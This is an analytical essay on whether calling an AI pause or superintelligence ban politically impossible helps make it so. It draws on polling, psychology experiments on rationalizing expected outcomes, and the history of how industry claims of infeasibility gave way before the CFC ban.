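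The technique might work when one person makes both requests. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Colleagues who would not support the original bill may see the narrower ban as a concession. Casar could equally have just retreated to the part of the proposal with the most support, and one case isn't enough to tell.

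### When somebody calls a policy impossible

An experiment on infeasibility claims would be simple to design. All participants would read about the same proposed AI pause. One group would also read that an expert considers it politically impossible, and another that an expert considers it harmful. Researchers could then test whether calling a pause impossible reduces support as much as calling it harmful. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, on AI or any other policy. The closest evidence comes from research on climate change.

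In 2020, William Lamb and colleagues listed twelve arguments that accept climate change but justify delay. One of them is that the necessary change is impossible because a democratic society would never support it. DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn't Denial* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey that asked more than 1,500 Americans about such beliefs. Most of the twelve were widespread, and some were more closely related than others to people's views on climate policy. A survey like this cannot show that believing a policy is impossible makes people oppose it, because people who already dislike a carbon tax, for example, may find it comfortable to think it could never pass.

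Experiments on gloomy messages can show cause and effect, but the messages tested were about danger, not feasibility. In one set of results reported in Scientific American, doom-laden messages about climate change had no effect on support for climate policies but reduced the effort people put into a task that paid for tree planting. If infeasibility claims work similarly, polls would keep showing majorities for a pause while fewer people wrote to their representatives or joined a protest. A campaign would find this drop in action hard to detect, because most polls measure opinions.

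Fang and Innocenti, in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, tested something close to the reverse of an infeasibility claim. They showed 2,688 Americans videos that corrected false impressions of how much other people supported climate action, explained how a carbon tax that returned its revenue equally to the public would work, or did both. Support for the tax rose at first, but the increase faded over several months. The combined video also cut strong opposition by more than 20 percent, and that effect lasted. People's beliefs about others' views also affected whether they thought the explanation was politically biased.

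This suggests how an infeasibility claim could affect the public. A person who hears that nobody will ever accept a pause may conclude that most others oppose it, and then treat arguments for a pause as partisan. This inference is uncertain, because spreading a false belief may not have the opposite effect to correcting one. The experiment also suggests that campaigners would do better to reduce strong opposition than to build enthusiasm, since a legislator can more easily vote for a bill that most voters mildly like than for one that a third of them hate.

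### From a six-month pause to a bill

Proposals for AI restraint have become more demanding since 2023. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. This mix of signers fits Overton's choice to keep his scale separate from left and right.

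In September 2026 the proposal reached Congress as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In TIME that month, Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of "waiting for another warning shot". Miotti founded ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition.

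The bill's critics argued on the merits as well as on feasibility. Townhall's *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) called a ban unwise and recommended regulation and security measures, and the Reason article's title objects to the bill's breadth. Opponents seldom make such arguments against an idea that they think nobody could take seriously. The critics also presented regulation as the sensible alternative to a ban, as the popular version of the Overton window would predict, though Townhall's contributor might have favoured regulation anyway.

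A ban on superintelligence has moved from radical to somewhere near acceptable on Treviño's scale. The evidence of a shift is weaker under Lehman's definition, because Sanders does not face voters again until 2030 and has often sponsored bills that other senators thought hopeless. Much stronger evidence would be a politician in a closely fought seat campaigning for the bill and keeping the seat, or a dozen such politicians saying privately that they could.

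Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that people miss how far the window has moved because they forget what they used to think. Elmore recalls that AI safety experts in Berkeley said a pause was "all but impossible", technically and politically. They granted that it polled well, but said voters did not care enough about it and that extinction was too strange a subject for a mass movement. In June 2026, Elmore pointed out that Americans now ranked AI danger above abortion or guns as an issue. Mitt Romney, a former presidential candidate, had just called the risk of extinction from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority".

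This account is one campaigner's memory of private conversations. The experts seem to have been right that voters in 2023 did not care much, and no government has adopted a general pause since. But they were wrong that the subject would stay too strange for politicians. Elmore also counts the government's use of export controls that June, which temporarily cut off access to Anthropic's newest models, as a partial pause. That overstates the order, which restricted who could use the models but did not stop anyone from developing new ones.

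Elmore's forgetting could matter more generally. Someone who has forgotten that most Americans opposed same-sex marriage in 2000 will underestimate how quickly opinion can change and give too much credit to experts who say voters will never accept a pause. But people also forget the many proposals that activists wrongly expected to become popular, which makes change look more likely than it is.

### Advocacy or AI progress

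Campaigners take credit for these shifts, but AI also changed a great deal over the same three years. The open letter appeared eight days after the release of GPT-4 and four months after ChatGPT had introduced millions of people to AI. Miotti's phrase about a warning shot is an appeal to events. Overton's account includes events as well as ideas and movements, so a shift caused entirely by better AI would still fit it. But such a shift would mean that the campaigners had mattered little, and so that discouraging them in 2023 would have made little difference.

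The Mackinac Center's own example of drunk driving is clearer evidence that a campaign can change opinion than the case of AI, where the hazard and the campaign grew together. In 1980 Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving after a drunk driver killed her daughter, and over the following decades every American state adopted tough penalties. Drinking before driving did not become more dangerous in that time, so a growing hazard cannot explain the change in opinion.

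Timing would help a little in working out whether AI progress or campaigning raises concern about AI. If concern jumps in the weeks after each powerful new model and stays flat after each open letter or march, AI progress is the more likely cause. But campaigners time their letters to follow new models, and journalists cover both at once, so it would be hard to tell which one caused a jump.

Comparing places would work better, because new models reach the whole country at about the same time, while campaigners reach different places at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voter support for a ban rises from 30 to 45 percent in districts where campaigners hold meetings, and from 30 to 42 percent in similar districts without meetings. AI progress and national news would then account for about 12 points of the rise, and the local campaign for 3. Campaigners tend to choose places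 that are already sympathetic, so the comparison would be much more convincing if they picked the districts at random.

ControlAI and similar groups could do the same with legislators. A group that plans to brief 200 offices could do so in random order, and halfway through the briefings a researcher could ask all 200 which AI bills the member would feel safe supporting. This would measure the window as Lehman defines it. The researcher could also ask each office what it has heard from experts about whether a pause is possible, which would show whether infeasibility claims reach the people whose beliefs set the window.

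Even a good comparison could understate the effect of advocacy. Kingdon's account of policy windows suggests that policy change often requires both an event and a prepared proposal. Suppose campaigning alone adds 1 point to support for a bill and a serious AI accident alone adds 5, but the two together add 20 because there is already a bill to rally behind. A study that ended the month before the accident would find that campaigning added only 1 point. If campaigners gave up because of that finding, the accident would add 5 points instead of 20.

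## What people accept when they think AI cannot be stopped

Voters' opinions help set the Overton window, and a claim that AI is unstoppable may change those opinions directly. People tend to resist an outcome while it looks avoidable and accept it once it looks certain. Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming regardless may start to see it more favorably, or may still dislike it but see no point in trying to prevent it. Psychologists have shown in experiments that people do come to see outcomes more favorably when they look certain, but polls about AI show little sign of this.

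### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people adjust what they want to what they expect. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each survey opened with a forecast from experts who had supposedly predicted the last four presidential elections to within one percentage point. The five versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

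Republicans and Democrats both rated each candidate higher when his victory looked more likely, though the trend was weaker for Democrats rating Bush (p = 0.07). Kay and colleagues call it "sour grapes" when people mark down a favourite who looks likely to lose, and "sweet lemon" when they warm to an opponent who looks likely to win. The 88 independents and undecided people showed no trend. Kay and colleagues think partisans were trying to cope with an outcome that mattered to them, because people without a party should have moved most if the cause had been following the crowd.

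The forecast contained nothing about either man's merits, yet it changed how much people wanted each man to win. Experts who say that nobody will stop AI are also predicting an outcome without judging its merits. But people also learned from the election forecast how others planned to vote, which can itself be persuasive. Kay and colleagues therefore ran another study, in which 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a tuition change. Students minded a very large increase less when it was described as more likely, and wanted a very large cut less when it was described as less likely. The stated chance did not affect their ratings of small changes.

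These were shifts in degree. Republicans still much preferred Bush, and students always preferred a cut to an increase. A similar effect on attitudes toward AI would soften opposition without turning many opponents into supporters.

### Certain rules and doubtful ones

Other psychologists have found that people value a freedom more when somebody tries to take it away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the reaction depends on whether the restriction looks certain. They told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. Others read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

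Students who thought the law was certain liked lower speed limits more than students who read only the experts' view did (a standardised effect of 0.26), while those who thought it was merely likely liked them less (−0.18). The effects were larger among frequent drivers (0.41 and −0.40), and infrequent drivers hardly reacted.

In a second study, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. When the American ban was certain, they cared less about being able to use a phone at the wheel. When officials might still vote it down, they cared more, even if the chance of that was "quite small". The certainty of the Indian ban made no significant difference. This suggests that people were not simply inferring that a law with no opposition must be good.

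If these results carry over to AI, an infeasibility claim could weaken restraint in two ways. People who dislike AI may accept it more readily if it looks unstoppable, and people who build or depend on AI may fight a pause harder if they hear that it will not last. But the same psychology would help a pause that looked certain, because a signed treaty with inspectors in place would give opponents a reason to accept it. Laurin and colleagues count a restriction as less than absolute if it is temporary or hard to enforce, and a pause is temporary by definition. Their theory implies that a pause would provoke more resistance than a permanent ban on the same work.

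How firmly people make the claim may matter too. The students in Kay's study became steadily more accepting of a large tuition increase as its likelihood rose from 20 to 80 percent, whereas Laurin's participants resisted a ban unless it was certain. It isn't obvious which pattern fits AI, because AI changes people's lives without forbidding them anything. If the second does, telling people who fear AI that a pause is very unlikely could make them angrier, while telling them it is impossible would calm them down.

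Laurin later looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), by surveying people just before and just after a change took effect. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the sample sizes. In San Francisco, 29 residents answered just before a ban on selling plastic water bottles and 50 the following week, and the later group liked the ban more. In Ontario, 127 smokers answered two days before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and 121 two days after. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, smokers surveyed after the ban said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had reported in an earlier survey.

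Laurin also questioned 621 Americans twice before Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration and once in the three days after it. Afterwards they were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about Trump as more negative, and even people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration tended to see him more positively than before.

Two of these three changes were restrictions, which should encourage campaigners for an AI pause. Laurin concluded that polls about a proposed policy overstate the opposition it will meet once it is in force. A politician who fears a backlash against a pause may therefore be overestimating it. But the surveys covered only days, so they cannot show whether the acceptance lasted, and 29 people is a very small sample. Changes in attitude may also matter less than the rule itself. After part of Britain introduced a 5 pence charge for plastic bags, shoppers'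 attitudes to bags changed, but this explained only 5 to 8 percent of the change in their behaviour.

The wider research on how people justify things to themselves has also had a setback. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* reports that 39 laboratories, with 4,898 participants, failed to confirm a classic finding that people who write an essay against their own opinion shift further towards the essay's position if they feel they chose freely to write it. The replication did not test how people respond to election forecasts or announced bans, so it does not refute Kay or Laurin. But both drew on that tradition, and their studies were much smaller.

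### Misjudging what other people want

People may also keep quiet because they think they are alone. Pluralistic ignorance is when most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans to guess what percentage of the country supported each of four climate policies. They compared the guesses with same-year surveys that used the same policy descriptions. Support for a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies was 67 percent, but the average guess was 37 percent. Support was 80 percent for wind and solar projects on public land and 66 percent for the Green New Deal, a large package of climate and jobs measures, while the average guesses were 43 and 38 percent. Between 80 and 90 percent of people guessed too low.

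Some of this may be ordinary ignorance. Many people answered about 50 percent, as someone with no idea might, which is too low for any policy that most people support. But the average guess was below half for every policy, so people were not just unsure but mistook a majority for a minority. Sparkman told Princeton University (2022) that people fall into the trap of thinking "I support this but I think other people don't", and conclude that in a democracy there is little left to do.

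The same pattern appears outside the United States. IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey* describes close to 130,000 interviews in 125 countries, which Andre, Boneva and colleagues analysed in 2024. Our World in Data reports that 69 percent of people said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but people on average thought only 43 percent of others in their country would. People underestimated one another in every country. However, people who say they would give may not do so, and 43 percent may be closer to the share who would really pay. This objection is weaker against Sparkman and colleagues, who asked only about support.

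Misperceptions like these would make it easy to believe an expert who says that no democracy would accept an AI pause. Sparkman and colleagues also say that people's perception of public opinion can lag behind actual opinion by decades, especially when opinion has changed recently and no law has followed. Opinion on AI fits that description. Politicians' staff can make the same mistake. One earlier study found that many congressional staffers underestimated their own district's support for limits on carbon pollution.

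Nobody seems to have asked Americans how many other Americans they think want to slow or stop AI. The question would be cheap to add to an existing poll. The gap between estimated and actual support could be smaller than for climate policy, because AI divides the parties much less and people may hear friends on both sides share their worries.

### How the question changes the answer

Polls that ask simply about a pause find large majorities in favour. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in summer 2025, 67 percent of 1,509 Americans favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16 percent opposed it. The question began by saying that some experts had proposed the idea and gave no argument against it. That autumn, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The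 U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 percent of 2,000 adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development.

The best evidence on wording is a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The pollsters offered the same voters several different choices.

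| Question | For restraint | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must show that they can control smarter-than-human AI before they make it | 82% agree | 8% disagree |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's, or have no regulation? | 63% ban | 17% no regulation |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's, or set mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban | 66% standards |
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with no AI rules? | 57% ban | 21% allow |
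| Ban local data centres, or allow them with AI guardrails? | 38% ban | 47% allow |

Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell from 63 to 21 percent when voters could choose safety standards instead. In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it, and at least 48 percent must have both agreed with this and preferred standards to a ban. These views are consistent, because a company could go well beyond today's models without reaching superhuman ability. Both sides of the debate can quote the poll, with campaigners citing the 82 percent and critics the 21 percent.

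The wording of the standards option also helped it. It described guardrails that would prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control. Voters who believed this could expect more powerful AI without its worst dangers, so they had little reason to want a ban. Campaigners for a pause say that nobody yet knows how to write such standards, and a fairer test would tell voters that experts disagree about whether the guardrails would work. It would also be useful to test a question that told voters a ban could be enforced, because some may have rejected the ban only because they assumed it couldn't be. The institute also favours regulation and recruited people through online panels that anyone can join, though the large swings between questions matter more here than the exact percentages.

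Claims that AI is inevitable don't seem to have made people warmer toward it. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, lists an August 2023 poll in which 72 percent of voters preferred to slow down AI development and a March 2026 poll in which 66 percent of Americans agreed that it needed to slow down. The questions and samples differed, so the six-point fall may not reflect a change in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 2 percent said it was advancing too slowly. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31 to 27 percent in a year, though it was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

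### Whether people expect anyone to stop it

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report on its autumn poll, comes closest to measuring perceived feasibility. Pollsters asked people what they thought would happen with "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds them. Seventy-five percent thought expert-level AI would be developed, and 15 percent thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67 and 23 percent. About two thirds of Americans wanted a pause, but a similar share expected companies to build superhuman AI anyway.

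This question measured whether people expected superhuman AI to be built, not whether they thought it could be stopped. People who expected companies to build it may have thought that governments could not stop them, or only that governments would not try. The "prevented" answers also combined government action with technical failure. Just before answering, people had read that several companies were working on such systems, which may have made success seem more likely. A better question would be "If the United States and China agreed to stop the development of superhuman AI, do you think they could?"

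Even so, the poll contains some evidence against the sweet-lemon effect. Among people who scored high on knowledge of what AI could already do, 77 percent expected companies to build superhuman AI, and 79 percent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Among low scorers, the figures were 54 and 48 percent. People over 55 were also more likely than younger adults to expect superhuman AI, and they were overrepresented among those who opposed building it under current conditions. Knowledge probably affects both answers, and well-informed people might worry even more if superhuman AI seemed avoidable. But if expecting it makes people like it, the effect is too weak to show up in these results.

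Beliefs about China may make stopping AI seem more hopeless. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 36 percent of Americans said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 percent said the United States was, although American companies make the most capable models. People who think the United States is already behind will probably find a pause more frightening and be more easily convinced that China would never join one.

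### Who gains from talk of inevitability

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that the industry helps to produce the belief that nobody can stop AI. It said that companies building large models keep claiming AGI is months or weeks away because this helps them raise money for chips and data centres. In its view, these claims give the debate a "veneer of inevitability" by implying that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. Governments then have an excuse not to regulate the systems that already affect people. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that people were not set up to coordinate on climate change and that society should build data centres and let AI solve the problem. Schmidt used the claim that climate cooperation is infeasible to argue against restraint on AI.

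AI Now describes a motive for calling AGI inevitable, though it doesn't measure what the public believes. Its account suggests another way a prediction can be self-fulfilling. If investors believe that AGI is inevitable, they pay for the computing power that makes it more likely. This is Merton's bank run in reverse, with confidence bringing money in. But such spending can fail, and AI Now recounts that in the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on an ambitious AI programme, partly out of fear of Japan, and missed its goals.

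AI Now also blames people who warn about extinction for making AI look all-powerful and feeding the idea of an arms race with China. They may do so, but many of them also argue against resignation by saying that governments can and should stop. AI has also improved quickly since AI Now called current models shallow, which gives the public a reason besides marketing to expect more powerful AI. It would be hard to tell how much of the 67 percent comes from marketing and how much from using the products.

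### Whether one pause would change minds

As part of the case for pausing as soon as possible, Grace argues that most people strongly dislike AI but feel powerless because they believe technological progress cannot be stopped. Grace expects that if they saw institutions stop it once, they would oppose AI more actively, and a second pause would be easier than the first. Laurin and colleagues similarly suggested, about the 2011 uprisings in the Middle East, that people put up with a regime while it looks permanent but may turn against it when they see that similar regimes have fallen.

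One reader of Grace's essay answered that Covid restrictions had made the public less willing to accept such measures again. A precedent helps only if people later think it was fair and worked. Covid rules were temporary and often changed, so Laurin and colleagues would expect people to resist them. Another reader replied that a pause in AI research would hardly affect most people's daily lives, whereas lockdowns had affected everyone's. The speed-limit experiment supports this reply, since people who seldom drove did not react against the lower limits. But a pause that sank technology shares would reduce many people's savings. It would also affect people who build AI, and in the Future of Life Institute's poll 52 percent of AI workers supported unrestricted development. Another objection was that a premature pause might let China catch up without making anyone much safer, and so discredit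 the idea of pausing.

Another reader questioned whether the public hates AI and suggested people have mixed feelings, since AI apps have been near the top of the download charts for years. Polls support this, and "hates" is too strong a word. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 56 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 18 percent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found more concern than excitement, but 51 percent of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83 percent thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 64 percent thought that AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to. If a pause left existing chatbots running, people would not have to give up tools they use to avoid a future they fear.

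Opposition to local data centres may show how people respond when AI looks stoppable. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 31 percent of them strongly, and 21 percent were in favour. This would fit Grace's argument, since residents can hope to win a planning dispute but not to stop a research programme. But they also worry about electricity bills, so the poll doesn't show that they object because they think they can win.

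The export controls that cut off access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 offer a rough test. If Grace is right, Americans who heard about the controls should have become more confident that governments can control AI, and more willing to demand that they do. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on surveys that asked the same core questions in February and March and again from June 16 to July 19, a period that overlapped with the controls. The controls restricted only access, so a small effect would be unsurprising. For a proper test, pollsters should start asking now whether people think governments could stop AI, so that they can compare answers from before and after any real pause.

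## How bans on ozone-destroying chemicals became practical

Nobody has tried a general pause in AI development, so the claim that one is infeasible is untested. Governments did ban chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), after companies and expert advisers had said for years that industry could replace only some of them. CFCs are cheap, nonflammable, nontoxic chemicals that rarely react with other substances. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel sprays, make the bubbles in plastic foam and clean circuit boards. DuPont, the largest producer, sold them under the name Freon and owned nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity.

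CFCs turned out to be harmful because they are so stable. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of CFCs in the air and found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs rise slowly into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the reaction, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Molina and Rowland's account was still a theory, because nobody had observed any loss of ozone.

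### What industry and its advisers said

DuPont argued that the science was too uncertain to justify restrictions and that restrictions would cost too much to be practical. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), a company spokesman estimated that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. Those figures covered the industries' entire contribution, and the country would lose only part of it by switching to other chemicals. DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research and promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a significant threat.

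Spray cans were the first products to move away from CFCs. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them in its aerosols. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. A DuPont spokesman complained that the government's timetable "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products". The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. European governments did much less, and by one estimate DuPont and other US producers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the American action.

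Two expert studies then looked at the remaining uses. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone protection, summarises them in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*. In June 1980, the RAND Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 percent at any price, while a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50 percent. The law professor Rabin explained in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* that RAND thought technical standards could not reduce CFC use in some of the most important applications, including car air conditioners and building insulation. RAND also expected CFC production to grow by 7 percent a year, which would cancel out a 25 percent cut in little more than four years.

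RAND was working for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which wanted to regulate CFCs, so lobbying does not explain its pessimism. But Parson argues that the people who best understood how to replace CFCs worked for the companies concerned, and that advocates of deep cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut them. RAND's other studies were less discouraging. *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (Palmer and Quinn 1981) estimated that such a cap would cost the economy $275 million to $342 million in total over the 1980s and cause up to 2,000 layoffs. *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz, Dole et al. 1982) examined about 100 methods and found nine that could cut non-aerosol emissions by about a third without serious effects on the national economy.

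In October 1980 the EPA proposed to freeze CFC production and make deeper cuts once other countries did the same. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC producers and users, to oppose the plan. Opponents could also point out that the United States accounted for only a third of the world's emissions. The EPA calculated that a 70 percent cut by the United States alone would reduce the eventual loss of ozone from 32 percent to 26 percent.

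### Why DuPont stopped looking for substitutes

DuPont began looking for safer chemicals in the mid-1970s. According to Dialogue Earth, it identified HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Soon afterwards the threat of regulation faded. The National Academy of Sciences, which had predicted in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent in 1982 and 1983 reports. The new Reagan administration had little sympathy for more rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

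Heckert was right about the market. Customers would not pay more for a new coolant while the old one was legal and cheap, so companies had no reason to build factories for it. Without those factories, banning CFCs seemed to mean giving up refrigeration. Industry's ability to do without CFCs therefore depended partly on whether companies expected the government to make them try.

It is less clear that claims of infeasibility caused the delay. They met some of the four conditions for a self-fulfilling claim, since expert advisers largely accepted the industry's view and the EPA's proposal went no further. But the fall in predicted ozone loss gave officials a better reason to wait. Industry also seems to have thought the danger was imaginary. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, later conceded that in 1980 its members had expected careful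 research to eventually refute the theory. A company that believed this would probably have stopped its research on substitutes even if everyone had agreed that a ban was workable. The belief that most clearly helped keep substitutes off the market was that no regulation was coming.

### From the ozone hole to a treaty

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, which no model had predicted. Scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were responsible, but the picture of a hole in the sky alarmed the public in a way that a gradual decline had not.

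DuPont changed its position the next year. World production of CFCs had returned to its level before the aerosol ban, and two of the company's scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed and Fay also thought that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. In September 1986 the Alliance, and then DuPont, publicly supported an international limit.

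In a statement that month, DuPont said that several alternative compounds were environmentally acceptable and suited to some existing uses, and that it had published this finding in 1980. It said neither the market nor regulation had "provided the needed incentives" to bring them into production. Given those incentives, it thought it could introduce substitutes in volume in "roughly five years", the time needed to test their toxicity, build factories and adapt equipment.

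DuPont did little research between 1980 and 1986, so its technology can't have changed much in that time. If the EPA's proposal had gone ahead in 1980, a similar effort might have brought substitutes to market by about 1985, the year of the Antarctic discovery. This is a guess, because the five-year estimate came from DuPont, which still wanted to take 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while the EPA wanted ten.

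Some officials still doubted that a treaty would work. In March 1987 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* asked how likely it was that enough countries would join in time, given that only six to eight had ratified the convention the agreement would be based on. Six months later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998.

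Research on CFC substitutes revived quickly. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes a "once-cool" field that had become "a very hot race", with small firms such as Petroferm in Florida competing to replace CFC solvents. By April 1989, chemical producers were testing substitutes individually and in two international joint programmes, according to GAO's *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1989).

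In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well. McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries switch. President George H. W. Bush later brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. Fifteen years after Montreal, the world had cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 95 percent.

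### How engineers became problem-solvers

The Protocol's signatories needed regular advice on how much further they could cut, so in late 1988 they set up several expert panels, including one on technology. Parson explains that its organisers divided it into groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols, and recruited mostly engineers from companies that used CFCs. Until 1990 they excluded the companies that made CFCs, because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction.

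Companies do not usually lend their best engineers to a body that might recommend stricter rules for them, but these companies did because the Protocol had already committed their governments to halving CFC use, and the companies expected further cuts. Firms that depended on CFC solvents urgently needed replacements, which even a large company would struggle to find alone. The groups let engineers from competing firms work on such problems together, with protection from antitrust law. Members learned early which replacements worked, and could use or sell that knowledge. They also enjoyed working with the best people in their field.

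The organisers guarded against bias by putting people with conflicting interests in the same group. Someone who wanted to sell a new solvent had to convince engineers whose employers would lose money if it failed. The groups repeatedly reported that cuts could go further and faster than people had thought, and their judgments usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Many members later urged others in their industry to switch.

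Parson contrasts this with the studies of 1979, in which experts also advised on what was possible but mostly defended the status quo. Even under the Protocol, groups whose members thought they could block further controls attracted little serious effort and wrote weak reports. Parson concludes that assessments of technology have "much greater capability to alter the reality they are assessing" than assessments of science. The panels' effect is hard to separate from the treaty's, since companies would have looked for substitutes even without the panels. But companies kept cutting faster than the rules required, which suggests that the exchange of knowledge helped, or that they expected the rules to tighten.

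DuPont had hoped to sell electronics manufacturers a new solvent, but they switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their process so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. "The writing was on the wall," an environmental manager at one firm told Maxwell and Briscoe. In 1990 DuPont's spokesman warned Congress to be sceptical that industry could soon replace CFCs in every use without HCFCs, a related group of chemicals that do less damage to ozone. Congress limited HCFCs anyway and scheduled an eventual ban on the most widely used one.

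### Evidence of harm, profit and a handful of producers

The ozone hole is the most obvious alternative explanation for the ban, and without it governments would probably not have signed a treaty in 1987. But they signed before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the hole. *Chlorofluorocarbons and Halons that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1989), an Australian report, states that the consensus at the time was that no damage had yet been done. Soon after the signing, research aircraft found firm evidence that chlorine compounds were destroying ozone over Antarctica. This evidence helps explain why governments moved from halving CFCs to abolishing them.

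Evidence of harm made governments willing to regulate, but it did not make coolants cheaper or factories easier to build. Companies paid for those changes because they expected regulation. The evidence therefore explains why the process started more than why it succeeded. The case also offers little support for the hope that refuting infeasibility claims can restart a stalled debate, since a frightening discovery revived interest in a CFC ban.

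DuPont also stood to gain. Its main CFCs had made little profit since the late 1970s, when the aerosol ban left American producers with too much capacity. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few companies had the skill to make them. DuPont's European competitors suspected it had made a technical breakthrough that it wanted to profit from. Some observers have suggested that expiring patents mattered too, though DuPont officials denied it.

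Profit explains why DuPont supported a treaty better than it explains the timing. DuPont already had a patented process for HFC-134a and a weak CFC business in 1980, yet it fought the EPA's proposal and then cut its research. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that expensive substitutes would have a market only if governments created one. Once DuPont expected strict regulation at home, an international limit became attractive because it would also bind European producers, who had gained from the American aerosol ban. DuPont's claim that restrictions were impractical had partly reflected its interests, and the company changed its position when those interests changed.

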